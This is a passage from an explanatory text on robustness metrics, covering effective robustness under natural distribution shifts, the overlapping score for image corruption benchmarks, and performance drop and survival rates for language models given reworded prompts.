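τ = ρ + ( β(A_clean after treatment) − β(A_clean before) )

and for the ResNet-50 networks the bracket is −8.5 − 4.3, or about −13 points. In other words, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by so much that a typical network with the reduced clean accuracy would have lost 13 points on the neighbouring frames. The adversarially trained networks lost 8.5. On YTBB-Robust the cost was smaller, with an average relative robustness of −0.7.

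### Results on natural shifts

The line fits the standard networks very well on most of the natural shifts. Its r², the share of the variation in the logits that it accounts for, is 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and on the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on the single frames of YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's less well. Different network designs mostly fall at different points on the same line. Newer designs are usually more accurate on the shifted images, but by about as much as their clean accuracy predicts.

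Most robustness treatments also leave networks near the line. The main exception is training on more data, and even there the gains on ImageNetV2 are small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 is 2.1 points above the line. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which used 300 million additional images from a Google collection, is 1.1 points above it, losing 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the predicted 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection is 0.2 points below the line, so more images alone are evidently not enough to raise a network above it.

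To isolate the effect of quantity, Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. The networks with less data moved down the trend line, so their accuracy changed but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. This suggests that the benefit of larger collections comes from their variety, although the experiment only removed data from ImageNet and did not test larger datasets.

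The trend on ImageNet-A bends at the clean accuracy of the ResNet-50 that the dataset's makers used to select its images. Less accurate networks score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The bend results from this selection method, and Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines on either side of it.

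### From synthetic to natural shifts

Tests on edited images are easy to run, so they would be useful if they predicted performance on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested this by correlating networks' effective robustness on synthetic shifts with their effective robustness on natural ones. They left out the standard networks, which lie near the line by construction. Below, the rows for corruptions and attacks show averages over all those in the study, and the other rows show single corruptions from the saved ImageNet-C files.

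| Synthetic shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid, single frames | ImageNet-Vid, neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| All attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

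Networks' average scores under corruptions and attacks predict almost nothing about their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two data augmentation methods that distort training images, has a robustness score of 0.77 on the average corruption, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is only 0.7 points higher, at −0.1 points compared with −0.8.

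These low correlations need some caution because nearly all the networks are within about two points of the ImageNetV2 line. That leaves very little variation to predict, and a fair part of it is sampling error. The results show that training on corruptions brought no large gain on ImageNetV2, but they can't rule out a small one.

The results are different for neighbouring video frames, where the correlation for attacks is 0.84. This is plausible because neighbouring frames differ slightly, as do an image and its attacked copy. The opposite signs for noise and fog probably come from the adversarially trained networks, which do better on noise and worse on fog and also stand out on these frames. Because these networks had negative relative robustness, the high correlation is still no reason to use adversarial training for video.

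Training on a corruption may not help on another test set, even when results on the two are correlated. Brightness has one of the highest correlations with ImageNetV2, yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes is 0.3 points below the ImageNetV2 trend line. Another network, trained on changes in colour saturation, lost 1% of accuracy under such changes, compared with 12% for a baseline network, but on video it lost 18% and the baseline lost 19%.

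Results were better on ImageNet-R, a later test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix is 10.2 points above the line on it. Some networks trained on web images are up to 29.1 points above the line, but their training data may have included renditions. The weak evidence from real weather in the object detection benchmark agrees with most of these results. To know how a network handles a particular kind of real photograph, a developer has to test it on such photographs.

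### The choice of reference networks

Unlike a robustness score, which requires results from only one network, effective robustness requires results from many others, and the choice of those networks affects the answer. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 study of the same trend, uses the probit, a rescaling similar to the logit. It also points out that one can always construct networks that violate the trend by mixing a good network with random guessing.

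For example, one network in the illustration falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Replacing half its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes lowers these accuracies to about 0.45 and 0.42. The line predicts 0.33 for a clean accuracy of 0.45, so the altered network has an effective robustness of +9 points. Its robustness score is still 0.94. Only relative robustness, at −42 points, shows the damage. A network that guesses every time would have an effective robustness close to zero, which is more sensible than its robustness score of 1, but a network that guesses some of the time can score very well on both.

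A treatment that lowers a network's clean accuracy can raise its effective robustness, so small positive values for inaccurate networks deserve suspicion.

### Networks trained on different data

The choice of standard test set can change which networks look more robust. ImageNet is the natural choice for a network trained on ImageNet, but CLIP networks usually train on other collections. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP networks trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC networks had the higher trend line when ImageNet was the standard test set, but the ImageNet networks mostly had the higher one when the standard test set came from YFCC. Each group looked robust when the standard test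 set came from the other group's training data, because its low accuracy there led to a low prediction for its accuracy on ImageNetV2.

Their revision uses both standard test sets. If x is accuracy on one and y accuracy on the other, the prediction becomes

β(x, y) = expit( w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b )

which is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the predicted one. For networks trained on LAION's web images, the average over four shifted sets fell from 6.0 points to 0.0, and for the YFCC networks it fell from 2.6 to 0.8. The predictions also improved a great deal in some cases. For the comparison between ImageNet and LAION, r² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.22 to 0.98.

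Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP networks have no real advantage in effective robustness. Their method partly guarantees this result, because they fitted the plane to the same networks that they then judged, and a fit with two predictors is always at least as close as a fit with one. Their check on networks left out of the fit is a better test. For CLIP networks that other researchers had trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 when measured against the plane instead of a line. This supports the conclusion, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

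Whether to use the revised measure depends on the purpose. If LAION contains many drawings, training on it may make a network better at recognising drawings, and correcting for accuracy on LAION removes some of that benefit from the score. The correction suits a researcher who wants to know whether CLIP's training method adds anything beyond its data, but someone choosing a network to sort drawings benefits from the improvement whatever its source. Crabbé and colleagues knew of the revision and kept ImageNet as their only standard test set because they wanted to explain the difference that appears there.

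The method also requires knowing what each network was trained on, which rules out many commercial networks. Shi and colleagues add that the shifted test sets may now be familiar to networks trained on huge web collections, the same problem LAION-C's designers found with ImageNet-C.

### Shifts where the trend breaks down

The trend line was observed on certain test sets, and others behave differently. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes four patterns. Under a mild shift, accuracy on the standard and shifted test sets rises together. Under a severe shift, no network does well on the shifted set. In a third pattern, networks with similar accuracy on the standard set differ widely on the shifted one. In the fourth, the most accurate networks on the standard set do worse on the shifted one. The paper reports this last pattern on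 Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and on four of five other datasets.

One cause of a nearly inverse trend is a spurious correlation, in which a feature goes with the right label in the training data but not elsewhere. A network that relies on this feature more will do better on the standard test set and worse on the shifted one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the trend can also arise when networks memorise noisy training data with many irrelevant features. More data of this kind can make the problem worse.

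A rising trend over a whole shifted test set can hide a falling trend in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between several hundred and several thousand networks per dataset and searched each shifted test set for a subset on which higher clean accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy. On chest X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole shifted set but −0.60 over a subset with 77% of the images. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 in a subset of 1,000 images, about 16%. Infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden animals were more likely to be in this subset than pictures resembling the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight.

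A search designed to find a reversed trend will tend to find one, so the size of these subsets and the checks on them matter. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of networks and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the rising trend, and the images that networks most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the subsets varied a lot by dataset, and in PACS, where the shifted set consists of sketches, only about 6% of the images showed a clear reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues did not test ImageNetV2 or the other sets in the 2020 study, so the trend lines for those sets may be more reliable.

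Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular test sets show a rising trend because they leave out the changes in spurious correlations that would harm accuracy. On this view, a close fit to the line is a sign that the test set is too easy in this respect. The argument applies to benchmarks meant to test for spurious correlations. It is a weaker objection to ImageNetV2, whose makers only wanted to repeat the original test.

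Shi and colleagues suggest using effective robustness only where the line fits well enough. That would exclude the clearly inverse cases, but perhaps not the wildlife photographs. The photographs' overall correlation of 0.89 corresponds to an r² of 0.79, not far below the 0.83 that Taori and colleagues accepted for YTBB-Robust.

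## Corruptions that overlap and are counted twice

A training method that helps only with noise and blur improves results on 7 of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. In 2019, Laugros and colleagues kept only one noise and one blur to avoid this double counting, but they judged by eye how much training on one corruption helped with another. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) replaced that judgement with a formula, the **overlapping score**.

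### The overlapping score

To compute the score for two corruptions, c₁ and c₂, a tester trains three networks of the same design with the same settings. Network m₁ trains on images altered with c₁ as well as on clean ones, m₂ does the same with c₂, and the standard network s sees only clean images. The tester then measures the accuracy of all three on clean images, on images altered with c₁ and on images altered with c₂, and works out the robustness scores. If R(m, c) is the robustness score of network m on corruption c, the overlapping score is

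O = max{ 0, ½ · [ (R(m₁, c₂) − R(s, c₂)) / (R(m₂, c₂) − R(s, c₂)) + (R(m₂, c₁) − R(s, c₁)) / (R(m₁, c₁) − R(s, c₁)) ] }

Each fraction compares two gains over the standard network on the same corruption. The numerator is the gain from training on the other corruption, and the denominator is the gain from training on this one. If c₁ and c₂ are identical, both fractions are 1 and so is the score. If training on either gives no gain on the other, the score is 0.

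The 2019 study contains all the numbers needed for several pairs:

| Network | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Defocus blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | | |
| Trained on salt-and-pepper noise | 0.99 | 0.99 | | |
| Trained on defocus blur | | | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Trained on zoom blur | | | 0.89 | 0.98 |

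For the two noises, the fractions are (0.98 − 0.79) / (0.99 − 0.79) = 0.95 and (0.99 − 0.81) / (0.98 − 0.81) = 1.06, which average 1.00. For the two blurs, they are (0.94 − 0.80) / (0.98 − 0.80) = 0.78 and (0.89 − 0.61) / (0.98 − 0.61) = 0.76, which average 0.77. The other pairs give between 0.84 and 1.00 among the three noises and between 0.74 and 0.97 among the four blurs. The 2019 decision to keep one noise and one blur looks reasonable for the noises and a little rough for the blurs.

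One of the noise fractions is above 1 because the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did slightly better on Gaussian noise than the network trained on Gaussian noise. The formula allows this. The published scores have only two decimals, so rounding alone could put the overlap of these two noises anywhere from 0.95 to 1.06.

The score is much less reliable for mild corruptions. The standard network scored 0.95 on obstructions in 2019, so direct training could add only about 0.05. That possible gain is the denominator, so a change of 0.01 in the numerator changes the score by about 0.2.

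Averaging the two directions also loses information. If training on c₁ brings 80% of the direct gain on c₂ but training on c₂ brings no gain on c₁, the score is 0.4, the same as if training on each brought 40% of the direct gain on the other. The score can also be 0 when training on one corruption makes the network worse on the other.

### Overlap within ImageNet-C

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. They used 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and corrupted half of the images in each training batch. This required training thirty networks, one for each combination of corruption and design, and took two weeks on a single graphics processor. Training time grows with the number of corruptions rather than the number of pairs, because each network is reused for every pair that includes its corruption.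 The method still needs far more computation than a benchmark normally does, since most testers don't train anything.

The noises overlapped strongly with one another. The corruptions that damage fine texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped significantly. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' frequency explanation, since these corruptions mostly alter the abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

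The results for the two designs were very similar, which Laugros and colleagues take as a sign that overlap doesn't depend on the network's architecture, but two is a small sample and both are convolutional networks. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) tested a large family of small architectures on CIFAR-10-C and found that their rankings under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated. The two findings are compatible because the 2023 dataset varies the architecture, while the overlapping score varies the training data. A high overlapping score does not show that any network that does well on one corruption will do well on the other.

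### Balance and coverage

Laugros and colleagues use the score to look for two faults in a benchmark. One is a lack of **balance**, which means that average robustness over all the benchmark's corruptions correlates more closely with robustness to some of them than to others. To check for this, they average each corruption's overlap with all the others. A corruption with a high average has, in effect, several near-copies in the benchmark. Hardly any benchmark is perfectly balanced by this definition, so the useful question is how unbalanced a benchmark is.

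A benchmark **covers** a corruption if networks robust to the benchmark are also robust to that corruption. If the corruption has zero overlap with every member of the benchmark, the benchmark probably doesn't cover it. The method is less helpful when the overlaps are small but above zero, because the paper gives no threshold for how much overlap is enough.

To test for balance, Laugros and colleagues split the ImageNet-C corruptions into the eight that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven, which include JPEG compression. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four networks that other researchers had trained to be more robust. One was trained on stylized images as well as ordinary ones. The other three used AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image; ANT, which trains against noise chosen to be as harmful as possible; and DeepAugment,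 which distorts images by passing them through altered networks.

To test for coverage, they looked for corruptions with no overlap with any of the 15 and found two. "Border" paints a frame of one random shade, 10 to 45 pixels thick, around the edge of the image. "Obstruction" hides a square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels. The images are 224 pixels wide. The figures below are corruption errors, so lower is better:

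| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

The four networks improved on the ordinary one by 10 to 22 points on the overlapping group and by 5 to 10 points on the rest. The gains on the overlapping group are also larger as a share of the starting error, so its greater room for improvement doesn't explain the difference. ANT leads AugMix over the whole benchmark, but it would fall behind if the overlapping group's share of the weight dropped from 8/15 to below a third.

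Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains directly to ImageNet-C's imbalance, since researchers had used the benchmark to judge these methods during development. That is plausible for AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment. But the network trained with stylized images also gained twice as much on the overlapping group as on the rest, and it is not on their list of methods developed this way. Texture damage may simply be easier to train against than fog or loss of contrast.

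On border and obstruction, three of the four robust networks did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. AugMix, the fourth, did slightly better on border and equally well on obstruction. DeepAugment and ANT, the two best networks on ImageNet-C, were the two worst on these two corruptions. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C doesn't include hidden image regions, but weaker evidence of a wider gap in the benchmark, because border and obstruction both hide part of the picture behind a flat patch and may well overlap.

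The comparison uses corruption error, although the overlapping score uses the robustness score. Laugros and colleagues explain that corruption error is useful for comparing networks with different error rates on clean images. Corruption error doesn't correct for those differences, but a network can't improve it by getting worse on clean images, as it can with the robustness score.

### How much the training matters

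An overlapping score is specific to two corruptions at particular strengths and to a particular way of training. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found almost no overlap between two noises that look alike to people. They trained one network on salt-and-pepper noise and another on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Each did very well on its own noise but was close to chance on the other. Two more networks, each trained on every distortion in the study except one of these noises, reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise exceeded 70%.

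An overlapping score based on those accuracies would be close to 0, whereas the 2019 scores for Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise give 1.00. The difference between uniform and Gaussian noise seems too small to explain the gap. Geirhos and colleagues also used heavier noise, applied the uniform noise to grey, low-contrast images, and trained their single-distortion networks without clean images. Any of these could matter, but nobody has tested which one does. Consistent with this, Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian or speckle noise helped with a surprising range of unfamiliar corruptions, but only after they had tuned the noise properly.

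Research on attacks has a more careful procedure. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against five types of attack and tested each network on all five, for a total of 32 attacks counting each strength separately. They recommend testing each type over a range of strengths, from one that barely affects a network trained against it to one that substantially reduces accuracy or would confuse people. When they deliberately shortened the ranges, some attacks looked stronger than they had in the full results. Training against strong elastic attacks, which bend the image, improved accuracy on elastic attacks but reduced it on every other type, a pattern that appeared only at high strengths. A single overlapping score would hide a pattern like this, so computing the score at several severities would be better.

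### Finding overlap without retraining

Later researchers have mostly avoided training a network for each corruption. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, used one ordinary network to compare corruptions. They recorded how each corruption shifts the activity in the network's last hidden layer, averaged over many images, and treated corruptions with similar shifts as similar. They then built 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least like those in ImageNet-C, making sure that the new set was no harder than ImageNet-C for an ordinary network.

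Every data augmentation method tested had a higher error rate on the new set than on ImageNet-C. The increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for AutoAugment, which combines many image edits, to 7.3 for Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches. The ordinary network's error fell by 0.4 points. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, at 49.3% and 49.2% error, but had 56.6% and 52.4% on the new set. Five robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase. The similarity measure isn't perfect, since one of the 10 "dissimilar" corruptions is a noise much like ImageNet-C's impulse noise.

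*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) introduces corruptions that account for depth, such as blur that leaves objects at the focal distance sharp. It measures redundancy by correlating the errors that one network makes under different corruptions. The average correlation was 0.28 among the new corruptions, only slightly lower than the 0.32 among ImageNet-C's. Comparing robust classifiers is more informative, because ANT beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but not on the 3D set, as one would expect if its lead came from ImageNet-C's many noises and blurs.

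With results from many models, a tester can instead check whether two corruptions harm the same models. Hasan and Peng (2026) did this in *CrowdCC* for 23 corruptions and 26 crowd-counting models, using four datasets. Of the 253 pairs of corruptions, only haze and lens flare had a rank correlation above 0.90 (0.944), although haze is in the air and flare arises inside the lens. The median correlation was 0.66 for pairs from the same family, such as two weather effects, and 0.51 for pairs from different families.

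These correlations are probably too high, because Hasan and Peng measure the percentage rise in a model's error and pool the four datasets. Averaged over the corruptions, every model's error rose by 9% to 40% on one dataset and by 50% to 189% on another, where clean errors were much smaller. Any two corruptions will appear related because both produce larger percentage rises on the second dataset.

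### Overlap and performance on natural images

A balanced benchmark is more useful if it also predicts how networks do on real photographs. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested whether it does in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They computed overlap scores among 40 corruptions and grouped those with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five categories clearly corresponded to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, while the sixth was a mixture.

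Across 21 existing classifiers that were not used to create the categories, accuracy losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. This is the best evidence that the overlapping score measures something more general than the effect of one training procedure.

The team then drew thousands of random benchmarks from the 40 corruptions. For each one, they correlated the 21 networks' average loss of accuracy on the benchmark with their loss on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The table gives the averages:

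| Categories in the benchmark | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Mean correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Six corruptions from six categories predicted robustness to natural shifts almost as well as twelve from four. Including equal numbers from each category also helped, though only large imbalances made much difference. Replacing corruptions in the 12-corruption benchmarks to make the categories uneven lowered the mean correlation from 0.740 to 0.733 for moderately uneven benchmarks and to 0.680 for the most uneven ones.

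In the last rows of the table, going from one to three corruptions per category raised the correlation from 0.716 to 0.748, even though the added corruptions overlapped with existing ones. This is evidence against the overlapping-score paper's advice to add a corruption only if it overlaps with nothing already in the benchmark. Corruptions in the same category are similar but not identical, so each adds some information. Adding them does no harm as long as every category gets the same number.

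The team also published ImageNet-Syn2Nat, a selection of 18 corruptions that overlap as little as possible within each category. Its mean correlation was 0.748, the same as for random selections with the same structure. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P had lower means, between 0.65 and 0.70, but on ImageNetV2 their correlations were above 0.85, compared with 0.785 for the new benchmarks. The team has no explanation for this exception.

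Clean accuracy may be part of the explanation. The team measured robustness as clean accuracy minus accuracy after the shift, which they say requires networks with comparable clean accuracies. They say theirs are comparable, but the set runs from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101, and in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results networks of these two types were about nine points apart. After correcting for clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues found much weaker links, and no single synthetic shift that correlated highly with all the natural ones. The same caution applies to *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), which reports, for networks that label every pixel, correlations of 0.69 to 0.86 between raw accuracy on synthetic corruptions and on real street scenes in bad conditions.

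### When overlapping corruptions deserve more weight

Laugros and colleagues object to ImageNet-C's imbalance because they think robustness to several kinds of blur is no more valuable than robustness to changes in lighting. The overlapping score can't support this judgement about value. If most of a camera's bad images are blurred, a benchmark for that camera should give blur most of the weight, as Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness requires. Balance is a sensible default for a general benchmark, where nobody knows how often each corruption occurs.

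Suppose that 40% of a factory camera's bad images are out of focus, 40% have motion blur and 20% are too dark. Dropping motion blur as a duplicate and averaging the other two scores equally would give blur half the weight, although it accounts for 80% of the bad images. The tester could instead use the defocus score for both kinds of blur and give it a weight of 80%, leaving 20% for darkness.

That shortcut saves a test but can be inaccurate, because overlap measures gains from training, not the level of the scores. In the 2019 figures, defocus and motion blur have an overlap score of 0.79, but the standard network scored 0.61 on defocus blur and 0.74 on motion blur. Using the defocus score for both would considerably understate the network's robustness to motion blur.

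Hasan and Peng keep even their most strongly correlated corruptions separate so that operators can tell which problem to fix. Haze and lens flare harm the same models, but an operator who learns only that a model fails on "haze or flare" doesn't know whether to change the lens.

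## Language models given reworded or altered questions

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Users direct it with a prompt, a written instruction such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative". People rarely word an instruction the same way, so the everyday perturbations for these models are typos, synonyms and paraphrases instead of fog and blur.

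### The performance drop rate

The ratio reached language models through Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first released as PromptBench. (That name now belongs to a general software library, described in *PromptBench* (2023).) Clean performance varied widely between their models and datasets, so they divided by it and called the result the **performance drop rate**:

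PDR = 1 − A_φ / A_clean

This is the relative loss under another name.

Zhu and colleagues altered the instruction and left the test items alone, so one badly worded instruction could spoil the answers to a whole dataset. They used seven methods at four levels:

| Level | Change to the instruction | Average PDR |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Typos, such as missing or swapped letters | 0.17 and 0.21 |
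| Words | Synonyms or words that fit the context | 0.31 and 0.33 |
| Sentences | Irrelevant text at the end, such as "and true is true" | 0.11 and 0.12 |
| Meaning | Instructions composed in six other languages, then translated into English | 0.22 |

The average over all methods ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4 and UL2, a Google model, to 0.69 for Vicuna, a small open model. The GPT-4 figure is too favourable. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with prompts built to fool ChatGPT, and such prompts did little harm to models they were not built for.

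Vicuna's worst results probably include many missing answers. Its average PDR was 0.83 on a dataset of film reviews with two labels, so its accuracy under attack averaged at most 17%, while guessing would give about 50%. A model that could no longer classify the reviews but still gave one of the labels each time would not score so far below chance.

All of these models are now long out of date, but later researchers have kept the metric.

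### Lost and gained answers

In the performance drop rate, as in the robustness score, lost and gained answers cancel out. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in a clean and an altered version:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Clean version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The robustness score is 75 / 80 = 0.94, which looks good. But only 60 of the 80 originally correct answers are still correct, so the **survival rate** is 75%. If a questions are right both times, b are lost and c are gained, then

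R = (a + c) / (a + b)

survival = a / (a + b) = R − c / (a + b)

Survival is therefore never higher than R, and it equals R only if every altered question the model gets right is one it also got right in clean form. The totals don't determine survival. If a model gets 80 of 100 clean questions right and 75 of the altered versions, its survival could be anywhere from 69% to 94%.

The model in the example also gets 75% right on the altered versions of the 20 questions it originally got wrong. Its result on the clean version of a question therefore doesn't help predict its result on the altered one, even though R is 0.94. The five-point fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance. If each of the 35 changed results were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur about half the time.

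Researchers who study attacks already count individual items when they measure the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that an attack turns wrong. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) lists this measure beside the performance drop rate. In the example, the attack success rate is 25% and the performance drop rate is 6%.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) wrote eight variations of each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. Their paper, *GSM-Plus*, reports the performance drop rate of 25 language models and their share of **accurately solved pairs**, in which the model gets both the original and the variation right. The other columns below are calculated from these figures.

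| Model | Original right (%) | Variation right (%) | Both right (%) | Lost (%) | Gained (%) | R | Survival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 0.92 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.6 | 61.2 | 51.4 | 22.3 | 9.8 | 0.83 | 70 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 56.7 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 24.4 | 7.7 | 0.71 | 57 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 26.2 | 18.7 | 20.9 | 7.5 | 0.66 | 47 |
| SEGO-7B | 68.7 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 0.65 | 59 |
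| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 0.61 | 30 |

Mistral-7B has a slightly higher robustness score (R) than SEGO-7B, a model trained for mathematics, but keeps far fewer of its original right answers. An inaccurate model has more wrong answers that an alteration can turn right, and R divides those gains by the model's low original accuracy. For LLaMA-2-7B, about half the right answers on altered questions are to questions it got wrong in their original form.

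### Answers that change without any rewording

A survival rate below 100% doesn't prove that the alteration caused the errors. Language models often generate words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right on any attempt, asking every question twice, unchanged, gives an R of about 1 and a survival rate of about 80%.

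Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, asked open models the same questions with ten differently worded prompts. In a separate test, they kept the prompt fixed and used five random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices. Their consistency rate is the share of all pairs of answers to a question that agree, whether right or wrong. This measure is demanding because if eight of ten answers are the same and the other two match each other, only 29 of the 45 pairs (64%) agree.

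When only the random seed changed, the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, varied by 2.3 points, but its consistency was only 54.4%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the highest consistency of any model was 69.8% across the ten prompts and only 74.6% across seeds. A tester who samples answers at random should therefore also repeat the unaltered questions and subtract the losses that occur on them.

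The most consistent model on both multiple-choice sets in the seed test was Qwen-2 7B, the smallest, despite its low accuracy.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) extends paired counting to many versions of each question. Let p be the share of a question's versions that the model gets right. The variance due to wording is the average of p(1 − p) over all questions. The brittleness score is this variance divided by the total variance of right and wrong answers. In the example with 100 questions, 35 have p = 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, so the variance due to wording is 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875. The total variance is 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.174, so the brittleness score is 0.50.

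Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each version only once, so they treat these shares as upper limits that may include random variation.

### Results for newer models

*Brittlebench* also gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the most harmful perturbation in each of four groups. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

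| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lower every model's accuracy by several points, while paraphrases barely affect most models. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. Judging each group of alterations by its worst member also makes larger groups look more harmful.

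Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, likewise found that paraphrases do little harm. She altered 100 GSM8K questions at five severities and defined a model's collapse point as the first severity at which R falls below 0.80. None of the four models collapsed under paraphrase. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also did not collapse under typos, reformatting or irrelevant sentences, whereas the weaker GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences. All four collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions.

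Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) report much higher figures in *Fragile Reasoning*. They changed names, or wrote "5 dollars" for "$5", in 677 GSM8K questions. Three small open models went from a right answer to a wrong one on between 28.8% and 45.1% of the questions. These percentages are of all questions, not just the ones first answered correctly, and the paper doesn't count answers that went from wrong to right, so neither R nor survival can be calculated from them.

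Mistral-7B's result is surprisingly high. It lost 63.1% of the questions with rewritten numbers, so it must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals. In *GSM-Plus*, a version of Mistral-7B without instruction training solved 39.6% of the whole test set. The newer version may be better, but the gap is large enough that the result needs repeating.

### Memorised test questions

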